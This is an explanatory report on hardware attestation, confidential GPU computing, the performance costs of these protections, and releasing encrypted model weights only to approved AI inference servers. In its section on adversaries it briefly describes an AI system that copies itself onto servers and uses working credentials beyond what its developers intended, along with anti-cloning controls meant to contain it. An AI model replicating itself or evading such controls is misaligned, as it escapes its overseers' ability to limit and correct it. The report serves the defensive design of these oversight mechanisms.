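# Hardware attestation and human authorisation for AI inference servers

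## What it means for an AI server to accept only authorised work

An AI inference server is a computer, usually in a data centre, that runs a trained AI model to answer requests, such as questions typed into a chat assistant. It normally runs whatever its operator loads onto it. A line of AI policy research that took shape from 2020 onwards proposes that the server, or the chips inside it, should run a program and a model only with another party's approval. The check would rely on secret keys inside the hardware, so that nobody has to trust the operator's word.

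These tools are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for anything that advances an AI policy goal, such as openness about what a company is running, through functions in the hardware that develops or runs AI. Some of the mechanisms it describes need only a software update on chips that already have the right security features.

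### Inside an inference server

An AI server has a general-purpose processor, the host, which runs the operating system and handles network traffic. It also has several accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, of which NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Network cards and switches join servers into clusters. The model is a file in storage, consisting mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on other hardware.

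Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how these parts work in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. When vLLM starts, it picks an accelerator, checks that the accelerator has enough memory, copies the model's weights into that memory, and reserves part of the rest for text in progress.

A request begins when the user's software finds the service's address and sends it a prompt. A front-end program checks and prepares the prompt, as NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* describes. The service's software splits the text into tokens, which are short pieces of text that each have a number, and queues the request. A scheduler chooses which waiting requests to run next. The host copies their tokens to the accelerator, which performs a long series of multiplications with the model's weights and produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the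 answer and repeats the process until the answer reaches a length limit or the model produces an end marker. It then turns the tokens back into text for the user.

The accelerator processes the whole prompt only in the first stage. After that, each pass usually handles one new token, because the accelerator keeps its intermediate results for the earlier text in a memory called the KV cache. For efficiency, the scheduler also joins many users' requests into one long sequence and runs them in a single pass. A permission that the hardware checks therefore applies more naturally to a server, a model and a period of time than to one person's question.

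All of this arithmetic needs the weights, the prompt and the answer in readable form. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Encryption on the disk and on the network therefore protects a model only until it is used, and then the hardware has to protect it. That hardware often belongs to another company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) records that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The weights, which are a developer's most valuable file, and its customers' private text then sit on machines that another firm's staff maintain.

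### The basic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one weight in a trillion-weight model produces a completely different hash. A machine can hash each piece of software as it loads and store the result, which engineers call a measurement.

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular private key. The signer keeps that key secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that would create its own pair of keys and sign its readings of how much computing it had done, so that an inspector could confirm that the readings came from that chip.

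The inspector still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to a real chip. A certificate, which is a signed statement about who owns a key, provides one. For instance, a chip maker can certify that a key belongs to the accelerator with a certain serial number. A valid signature doesn't show that a report is current, because a true report from last month still carries a valid signature today. The inspector therefore sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and checks that the signed report includes it. If the nonce is missing, the report was not produced for that check.

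Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, such as the code that prepares a GPU before the operating system can use it. With secure boot, the chip checks the maker's signature on this code before running it, and halts if the check fails. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that mechanisms in the iPhone's chip similarly keep unauthorised applications off the phone. Measured boot instead records a hash of each piece of code and lets the machine carry on, so whoever reads the record later must judge whether the code was acceptable.

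Each layer can check the next one up. The abstract for the talk *Extending the Chain of Trust into the KV Cache* (Boot Security Mastery Conference, 2026) traces this chain from the boot ROM, the code that runs first, through the firmware to the operating system, and notes that it usually stops where the AI serving software begins. The chain must start with a root of trust, which nothing else checks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) mentions the example of a secret key in isolated memory. An attacker who extracts that key can sign false reports that look exactly like true ones.

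A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor. Even the operating system cannot access its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed statement of the code it is running. Brundage and colleagues give the example of iPhones with face recognition, which keep the owner's face data in a physically separate TEE. Remote attestation combines most of these tools. The hardware signs its measurements along with a fresh nonce, and a remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

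### Machine, workload and permission

A control on a server can check which machine it is, what it is running, or who authorised that work. Proposals often blur these checks, although a server can easily pass one and fail another.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne, a researcher on hardware governance, distinguishes between verifying a machine and verifying its workload. Platform attestation shows an outside party, for example, that a chip is a genuine NVIDIA product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing, the use of TEEs, builds on this by also showing which code is running inside the protected area. Checking the code matters because a genuine, fully updated chip will run a stolen model as well as a licensed one.

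Permission to run a model is separate from the state of the machine running it. Suppose a developer lets a cloud company run a model until the end of March. On 1 April the machine is the same and every hash still matches, but the work is no longer authorised. Measurements of the machine can't show this, so somebody has to decide whether the work is authorised, and that decision has to reach the hardware in a form it can check, such as a signed licence with an expiry date.

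*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how organisations identify AI systems, distinguishes a credential from the integrity of the computer that holds it. A verifier needs to check both, because a stolen credential works as well as one used by its rightful holder. The study adds that verifying the hardware an AI agent runs on is not enough for governance, because it does not establish what the agent can do. A valid software credential also does not show that a person agreed to the work, since software can hold and use it. Designs that require a person's approval address this gap.

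Controls also differ in whether they detect unauthorised work or prevent it. CNAS makes this distinction between verification, in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, and operating licences, which must be renewed periodically for the chip to keep running. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides detection in two, sorting 20 mechanisms into monitoring, which shows what computers are doing; verification, which proves claims about what they are doing; and enforcement, which constrains what they do.

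Detection is less disruptive than prevention, but the forbidden job may finish before anyone reads the report, and somebody must then be willing and able to act. Prevention doesn't depend on anyone responding, but a fault in the mechanism stops lawful work too. The two can also be combined. If a model's owner keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only after a satisfactory attestation report, attestation can prevent forbidden work as well as detect it, though only for that model. The server could still run any other model whose weights are unencrypted.

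### Whom the controls are meant to stop

In this literature, an adversary is anyone who tries to get around a mechanism. CNAS stresses that this includes an ordinary company evading a regulation as well as a hostile power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies adversaries by role as well as strength, because the firm that trains a model, the firm that serves it, the person who later modifies it and the user who sends it questions can each cheat in different ways. Most of the designs are meant to stop one or more of five adversaries.

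Someone trying to steal a model's weights needs to succeed only once, because they can then run the copy on other chips without the original server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The top two describe systems that can withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation states. RAND's report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need those levels.

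Chip smugglers want the most advanced AI chips, whose export to China the United States has restricted since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The total is very uncertain. Indictments and press investigations have exposed only a little over ten schemes, and estimates of the full volume come from statistical models that rely on guesses about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains in the same piece that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require ways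 of verifying where exported chips are. Smugglers are a difficult problem for chip designers because they can work on a chip for as long as they like, and CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically built to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

A dishonest insider starts with legitimate access. Staff at cloud companies can use administration systems to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines, sometimes including the security settings. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to prevent its own operators from accessing any customer data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such promises hard to verify, though a third party did examine Amazon's. The insider could instead work for the model's developer. The white paper suggests that owners of models with dangerous capabilities may want to prevent even themselves from directly accessing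 the weights, from the start of training onwards.

Unauthorised work could also come from an AI system that runs copies of itself. O'Gara and colleagues list AI agents that seek power in ways their developers never intended among the longer-term risks. Such a system might already be running on an approved server and might hold working credentials, so a password does little to contain it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) offers guarantees against cloning as a partial answer. It describes a system called TALOS that ties each running copy of a program to one identity in the hardware platform, so that a second copy cannot pass as the first, and argues that such guarantees prevent covert replication of a model. But they do not stop a copy from running on a server that does not enforce them, so the case for these controls depends heavily on how many machines have them.

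The last adversary is a state that breaks an agreement. If two governments agreed to limit what their data centres do, each would have to check a rival that controls the buildings, the operators and the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that verifying compliance with rules on AI development and deployment in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and build another data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could run checks without revealing secrets. The report finds verification much less promising for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles. Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should show when it has been tampered with, as in nuclear inspections,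 but need not be tamper-proof.

These adversaries want different things, so a defence against one may be useless against another. Encrypting a developer's weights does not stop a smuggler from running his own model, and a thief who runs stolen weights on legally bought chips is unaffected by a licence that disables smuggled ones.

### From the 2020 report to the designs of 2026

The idea entered AI policy through a report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had authors from some thirty institutions. AI companies were publishing ethical principles that outsiders could not check. Brundage and colleagues looked for ways, not limited to hardware, to turn such promises into verifiable claims, meaning statements that evidence could show to be true or false. For example, a customer might want to know that a cloud service was not secretly running a weaker model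 than the one it advertised.

The report found that TEEs existed on ordinary processors but not on the specialised accelerators that AI work was moving to, and that designing the protection again for each generation of chips would be expensive. The loss of performance looked tolerable, at least at small scale. In one trial the report cites, a small image-recognition model took 12.9 minutes per pass through its training data inside a TEE and 12.3 minutes outside, and its final accuracy was 90.8% inside and 92.4% outside. The report called on industry and academia to develop security features for AI accelerators, and singled out as promising a guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip. It also gave a warning, which applies to every later proposal, that being able to verify a claim does not mean that anybody will verify it, or that anything will happen if the claim proves false.

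Part of the gap has since closed, because NVIDIA's H100 accelerator supports confidential computing directly. Meanwhile the purpose of the research shifted from trust between companies and customers towards national security. In January 2024 CNAS introduced the term on-chip governance and presented it chiefly as a way to enforce export controls. It argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had much of the necessary functionality. Google, for example, was already checking remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres. That August, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) outlined flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which are additions to accelerators designed with international agreements in mind. In December CNAS (2024) urged the US government to fund research and to exempt chips with approved security features from new export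 restrictions.

Work in 2025 was closer to engineering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out technical options for flexHEG. O'Gara and colleagues compared four families of mechanism: verifiable reports on workloads, limits on how many chips can connect, location checks, and licences. In September, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed putting thousands of small security blocks on every chip, each of which would check separately for a current authorisation. The same researchers had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch, which would be quicker to deploy, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it. In 2026, two surveys by Ansari rated how close such mechanisms are to use, one in April covering hardware and one in September covering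 inference.

### Why inference as well as training

Most early proposals were about training, the long computation that produces a model. Training a leading model takes a vast cluster of chips, which is hard to hide, and regulation focused on training for the same reason. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Ansari reviews these rules in the September paper and finds that none of the thresholds accounts for inference.

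That omission has grown more serious because a model's abilities no longer depend on training alone. A model can do better without further training by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning at greater length. Software that adds tools and a lasting memory can turn a modest model into a capable agent. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the European threshold, in a system that makes up the difference at inference.

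Hardware use has also shifted toward inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share had gone to research and development. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for total computing capacity.

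The list of adversaries is another reason to cover inference. Stolen weights do no harm until someone runs them, and the thief doesn't need to train anything. An AI system that copies itself is also already trained, so a rule that examines only training runs would miss both adversaries.

Inference is harder to control, however, because a model that took a huge cluster to train may run on a single server, and developers can compress some abilities into models small enough for consumer hardware. Ansari treats this as a limit on what controls at commercial providers can cover. Controls on data-centre accelerators have the same limit. They cover the largest models and the most widely used services, but not anything people can run at home.

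## How a server proves what hardware and software it is running

A server's operator can make its ordinary software display any version number or setting, so an outsider who wants to know what the server is running needs evidence that the operator can't alter. Remote attestation is the usual way to get such evidence.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for this process. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to send a secret model to the device. One computer can hold several roles, so a model's owner acting as the relying party could also run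 the verifier.

The verifier relies on two more parties. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can take measurements reliably and protect its signing key. A reference value provider, often the manufacturer again, supplies the measurements that count as acceptable. With an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and runs a verification service. Anyone who relies on the result is trusting NVIDIA to do each of these properly.

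### From the factory to a decision

The sequence begins at manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU leaves the factory with a private signing key fused into the silicon, and the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. A manufacturer can create such a key outside the chip and copy it in, or have the chip generate its own. Birkholz and colleagues explain that if the key is copied in, the factory must keep it secret all the way into the chip. A key generated on the chip never has to leave it, but the manufacturer must still make sure that the public key being certified is the chip's and not an attacker's.

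When the server starts, measured boot builds a record of its software. The machine has to sign each measurement or store it where the measured software can't change it. Otherwise a tampered program could replace its own record with a clean one. The root of trust has no such record, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer.

The GPU starts up separately, with its own secure boot. The hardware then blocks any change to the GPU's firmware until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

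On an AI server, the program that serves the model usually runs in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, and the confidential kind encrypts its memory so that the host's operating system can't read it. Intel's processors support this through TDX, and AMD's through SEV-SNP. In the reference design in NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the model's provider controls the virtual machine's contents, and the evidence includes measurements of the machine's disk image and launch settings.

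The verifier sends a nonce, and the hardware signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements. The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after receiving the challenge. The measurements may date from start-up, which could have been weeks earlier. A signed timestamp could also show that a report is recent, but unlike a nonce, it needs a trustworthy clock, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock inside them.

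Next, the verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and confirms that none have been revoked. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurements with the reference values. Its policy may require the measurements to match exactly, or it may accept any value in a list or range. The verifier then signs a result for the relying party.

That result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets the result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model suits a server with many customers because one check can cover all of them, but each customer must then decide how old a result to accept.

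The relying party makes the final decision under its own policy, and it starts by assuming that the server does not comply. If the result satisfies the policy, a customer might send the server a private document, or a model's owner might release a decryption key to it.

### Why processors and accelerators report together

The model's weights and the user's text pass through both the processor and the GPU, so a verifier that checks only one leaves part of their path unverified. The processor's report shows which software is in the virtual machine, but not what kind of GPU that software is sending data to. The GPU's report confirms that the chip is genuine without identifying the program that sends it data. Intel (2026) states that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE and depends on a confidential virtual machine to manage the data that flows to it.

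Birkholz and colleagues call a machine of this kind a composite device. Their example is a large network router with many slots, each of which produces its own evidence. One slot collects the evidence from the rest and sends it to the verifier. On an AI server, software in the confidential virtual machine collects the evidence.

Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, handles the combined evidence in a single request for up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. It checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, which compares that evidence with its reference values and returns a signed result. Intel's service places this result inside its own. The combined result has an entry for each GPU and a single true-or-false value that covers all of them.

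This arrangement makes Intel's service depend on NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service issues no result, and the nonce may expire before the server can finish. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids the live request, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An outage at NVIDIA could therefore stop a server from starting authorised work, even if nothing is wrong with the server.

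The verifier also needs to know that the reports describe parts working together. If the virtual machine and the GPU both sign the same nonce, they have answered the same challenge, but they might not be in the same server. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a verifier must not accept evidence from one environment as proof about another, less trustworthy one.

An encrypted session connects the virtual machine to the GPU. When the virtual machine starts, the GPU driver inside it and the firmware inside the GPU perform a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if others can see their messages. They use that secret to encrypt and authenticate the data they send each other. In Nertney and Mandakolathur's description, the key exchange comes before attestation, and programs can run on the GPU only after attestation has passed. Shutting down the virtual machine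 or resetting the GPU ends the session and destroys the keys, so the next session needs a new exchange.

### How one changed measurement causes a refusal

Suppose a developer rents a server with eight Blackwell GPUs and approves one disk image for the virtual machine that will run its model. A technician at the cloud company later adds a remote-login tool to the image to make faults easier to fix, but changes nothing else.

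| What the verifier checks | Approved image | Image with the added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and certificates | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches |
| GPU firmware and driver | Match the reference values | Match the reference values |
| Debugging disabled on the GPUs | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement of the disk image | Matches the reference value | Does not match |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

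The altered server starts normally and signs an accurate report. But the added tool has changed the hash of the disk image, so it no longer matches the approved value, and the verifier rejects the server even though the other checks pass. NVIDIA's reference design also requires the verifier to state which claim or reference value caused the failure, so the technician can find the problem.

The verifier cannot determine whether the new tool is dangerous. It would also refuse a server with an urgent security fix until somebody added the new measurement to the approved list. Someone also has to remove old measurements, because software that was acceptable last year may have a known flaw today. A chip's identity does not become outdated in this way, and the expiry dates in Intel's sample result reflect that difference. The certificate for the GPU's identity expires at the end of the year 9999,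 while the certificates behind the reference values for its driver and firmware expire in late 2027.

These lists are harder to maintain when each manufacturer has its own format. A proposed common format for reference values was still a draft in March 2026, according to an entry in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne calls the existing tools a patchwork and argues that governments need precise standards before they can require such checks or make agreements about them.

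### What a valid report establishes

A valid combined report supports four conclusions. The chips are genuine, because their certificates lead back to the manufacturers. The firmware and other measured software are known versions, because the measurements match the reference values. The protected mode is on, and debugging is off. The report is fresh, because it contains the verifier's nonce.

Checking the mode matters because NVIDIA also provides a version of it for software developers. The developer version still encrypts data, but it turns the GPU's performance counters back on, which Nertney and Mandakolathur warn someone could use to infer what the chip is doing. In the full mode, the GPU disables these counters and blocks the server's remote-management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for repairs, from any path to a customer's data.

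A chip can be genuine without being the one the relying party had in mind. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. To tell them apart, the verifier needs a list of particular devices. Intel's sample result includes an identifier for each GPU, which the verifier could check against such a list, but the result does not show who possesses the GPU.

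Attestation also covers a server's state only at the moment the server signs, and that state can change immediately afterwards. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a relying party that needs continuing assurance has to request attestation again. Repeated attestation can identify the program that is running, but it does not show that the program is safe.

All of this assumes that the hardware's secrets have not leaked. NVIDIA designed the protected mode to resist software attacks and basic physical ones, such as recording the traffic between the processor and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur say sophisticated physical attacks are outside its scope.

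### Product support in 2026

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At first it protected only one GPU at a time, a serious limit because the largest models need several. Ansari's April 2026 survey repeats an older statement from Petrie and colleagues that GPU confidential computing does not yet support work across several GPUs.

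That statement was out of date by the time the survey appeared. Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described support for several GPUs on both Hopper and Blackwell in August 2025. On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation in this mode covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA has announced that the mode is generally available, and its release notes for a later driver list the same eight-GPU arrangement.

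Hopper GPUs leave data unencrypted on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and rely instead on giving one customer the whole group of GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic, and up to eight GPUs can belong to one virtual machine.

The software for this arrived after the chips. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. A reply promised support in a later release, and eight-GPU B200 systems were later confirmed in the thread to work with a newer driver.

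Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a B300, a later Blackwell model, and found that two customers could each use a protected pair of GPUs in the same server at the same time, with each able to see only its own pair. But the host company's software still decides how the switches route data between GPUs, and customers can't check that software or its routing tables through attestation. A customer with a single GPU doesn't depend on this software.

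Eight GPUs are enough for many of the largest models. Each B300 in the server Yin and Wang used has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight have about 2.3 terabytes. At one byte per weight, they could hold a model with around two trillion weights, minus the space needed for users' text. Ansari's concern still applies to training, which can involve thousands of accelerators in many servers.

NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends the protected area to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and according to VentureBeat it is the first system to provide confidential computing across a rack's processors, GPUs and NVLink connections. NVIDIA launched the platform in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would offer it from the second half of the year. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin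 ramps into full production for fall launch* lists eleven cloud companies, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that these companies are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

A company can use confidential computing without checking its attestation reports well. In a December 2025 survey cited by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots, but 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestation. The survey was by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology.

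### Attestation that customers can check

A company that rents a confidential virtual machine can request the evidence directly and use it to decide whether to load its model. Someone who sends questions to another company's AI service may never see the evidence. In NVIDIA's reference design, the evidence goes to the verifier and to the service that holds the model's keys, while customers connect to an ordinary encrypted web address. This protects the model's owner from the cloud company, but customers have nothing to check unless the service also passes on the verifier's result.

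Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It gives the customer's device a larger role by making the phone the relying party. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's measurements match a software release in a public log. If they don't match, the phone automatically refuses to send the request, so the user doesn't have to understand attestation. The phone also encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can compare it with the log.

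With ordinary reference values, a company could approve one version of its software for inspectors and quietly run another. The public log addresses this weakness. If phones accept only versions in the log, Apple can serve them only with software that researchers have had a chance to find. Apple still makes the phone, the server chip and the software that performs the check, so its customers have to trust Apple even more completely than NVIDIA's customers have to trust NVIDIA.

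### What the protection costs in speed

Attestation adds no delay to individual requests, because it happens before the server starts accepting them. Encryption causes the ongoing slowdown, almost all of it in moving data and commands. Calculations inside the GPU slow down very little, because the chip's own memory is protected by an access barrier and is not encrypted. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of normal speed.

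Protection adds much more delay to communication between the processor and the GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared a B200 server with protection on and off, using the same hardware and model. Telling the GPU to start one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it.

This small delay adds up because a serving program may issue many such commands for each new token. The researchers calculated about 185 commands per step for the program vLLM running the model Qwen3.5-9B. At roughly 12 extra microseconds each, these add about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. The server's output fell from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179, a loss of about a third. The test ran only eight requests at once. The loss is smaller when a server handles more requests together,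 because the extra time per step is fixed.

Yin and Wang reached a different diagnosis on a B300 with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and 128 simultaneous requests. They traced 1.54 seconds of a 1.56-second slowdown to 1,138 small transfers of data to the GPU, each of which took 44 times as long as usual. Their tests ruled out the start commands as the cause. The two studies used different chips, models and numbers of requests, so both explanations may be correct for the systems they describe. Both studies attribute the loss to frequent small crossings and conclude that better software can avoid most of it.

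The measurements below show how much the losses depend on the conditions. The losses are in tokens produced per second, and "at once" refers to the number of simultaneous requests.

| Source | Hardware | Model and conditions | Loss with protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang serving program, 16 to 64 at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang, up to 32 at once, 256-token answers | Under 1% |
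| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), modified SGLang, 32 at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model and conditions | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, but 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, about 1.2 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 27.6% |
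| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang, 4 to 256 at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Yin and Wang measured the 1.1% loss on a lightly loaded server, where the extra delays fit into idle time. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings in its own results reach that level, and the median loss is 3.5%. All three sets of Blackwell measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Most of Yin and Wang's measurements are also single runs, which they present as evidence of large effects but not of small differences.

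Even so, the evidence supports a slowdown of a few per cent for a well-configured service that writes fairly long answers. Customers can't count on that result by simply switching the protection on. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that companies can move any model into a protected area without changing its code. The model will run, but it may lose more than a third of its speed, as in the tests of unmodified SGLang. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single vLLM setting raised output from 3,550 tokens per second to 4,104, compared with 4,522 on the same system without protection.

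Measurements on Hopper also show that the penalty depends on workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 and found that the penalty shrank as the server processed more requests together and as prompts grew longer. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in output, but the larger of its two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with protection on.

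The relative slowdown can be larger on faster chips. The same software and model lost about 10% of their performance on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on a B300, because the B300 finishes its calculations sooner while data transfers between the processor and GPU take just as long. A newer connection standard would let processors and GPUs exchange encrypted data without first copying it into a shared area of memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster, but it needs support from the processor, the GPU and their software.

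Starting a protected server can also be slow. Loading GPT-OSS-120B onto a protected B300 took 287 seconds with vLLM's default method, and Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential computing. The difference hardly matters to a developer who loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it matters far more if every newly authorised session has to begin with a fresh virtual machine and an empty GPU.

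## Releasing model weights only to approved servers

A failed attestation check has consequences only if the server needs something from whoever does the checking. A model's owner can encrypt the weights before they leave its systems and have a key service release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report satisfies a policy. If the technician who added a remote-login tool had altered a server under this arrangement, the server would still have held all the weights but could not have decrypted them.

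Model weights need controlled release because they can't be kept offline. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts them with the master keys of the organisations that issue the web's certificates and the keys of cryptocurrency holders, which can stay offline permanently. Weights are useful mainly for answering requests online, so readable copies have to be on machines that outsiders can reach. OpenAI wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU and only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. The statement contained no detailed design, and OpenAI called the technology nascent and its success "far from given".

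### From an encrypted file to a running model

A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design with three parties. The model owner has the weights, the data owner sends prompts, and the service provider, usually a cloud company, supplies the machines. Each party treats the other two as possible thieves. The design also assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage. The key reaches the server in five steps:

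1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key. The second key stays in a key management service, which uses keys on request without revealing them. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The service provider's software starts a program inside the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it. The program can communicate with the outside world only through a tunnel that the host runs.
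3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys and obtains an attestation report that includes the public one. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the report against its policy. If the report passes, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
5. The program recovers the data key with its temporary private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

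The temporary keys are necessary because the host relays every message. Without them, a dishonest host could forward a genuine report from an approved machine and keep the data key sent in reply. The temporary keys prevent this because the host can still copy the reply but cannot decrypt it.

The program inside the TEE contains no secrets, because anyone with its disk image could extract them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as a generic loader whose source code all three parties can inspect. The model owner wants to confirm that it will not leak the weights, and the other two want to confirm that it will not leak prompts. Whoever compiles the program could add something that is not in the source, so inspecting the source is not enough. To address this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are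 identical.

### Who holds the key and who writes the policy

The policy lists the measurements a server must show, and the model owner normally decides what goes on the list. The owner also has to choose where the key service runs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's account at the cloud company that hosts the model | The cloud company may already offer support for checking attestation reports | The cloud company, or an intruder in the owner's administrator account, could change the policy and decrypt the weights |
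| A separate machine that the owner controls | The cloud company cannot edit the policy | The owner must build a secure key service, check reports correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE on the inference server | The key never leaves the protected hardware | The owner still has to build the service, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for its keys |

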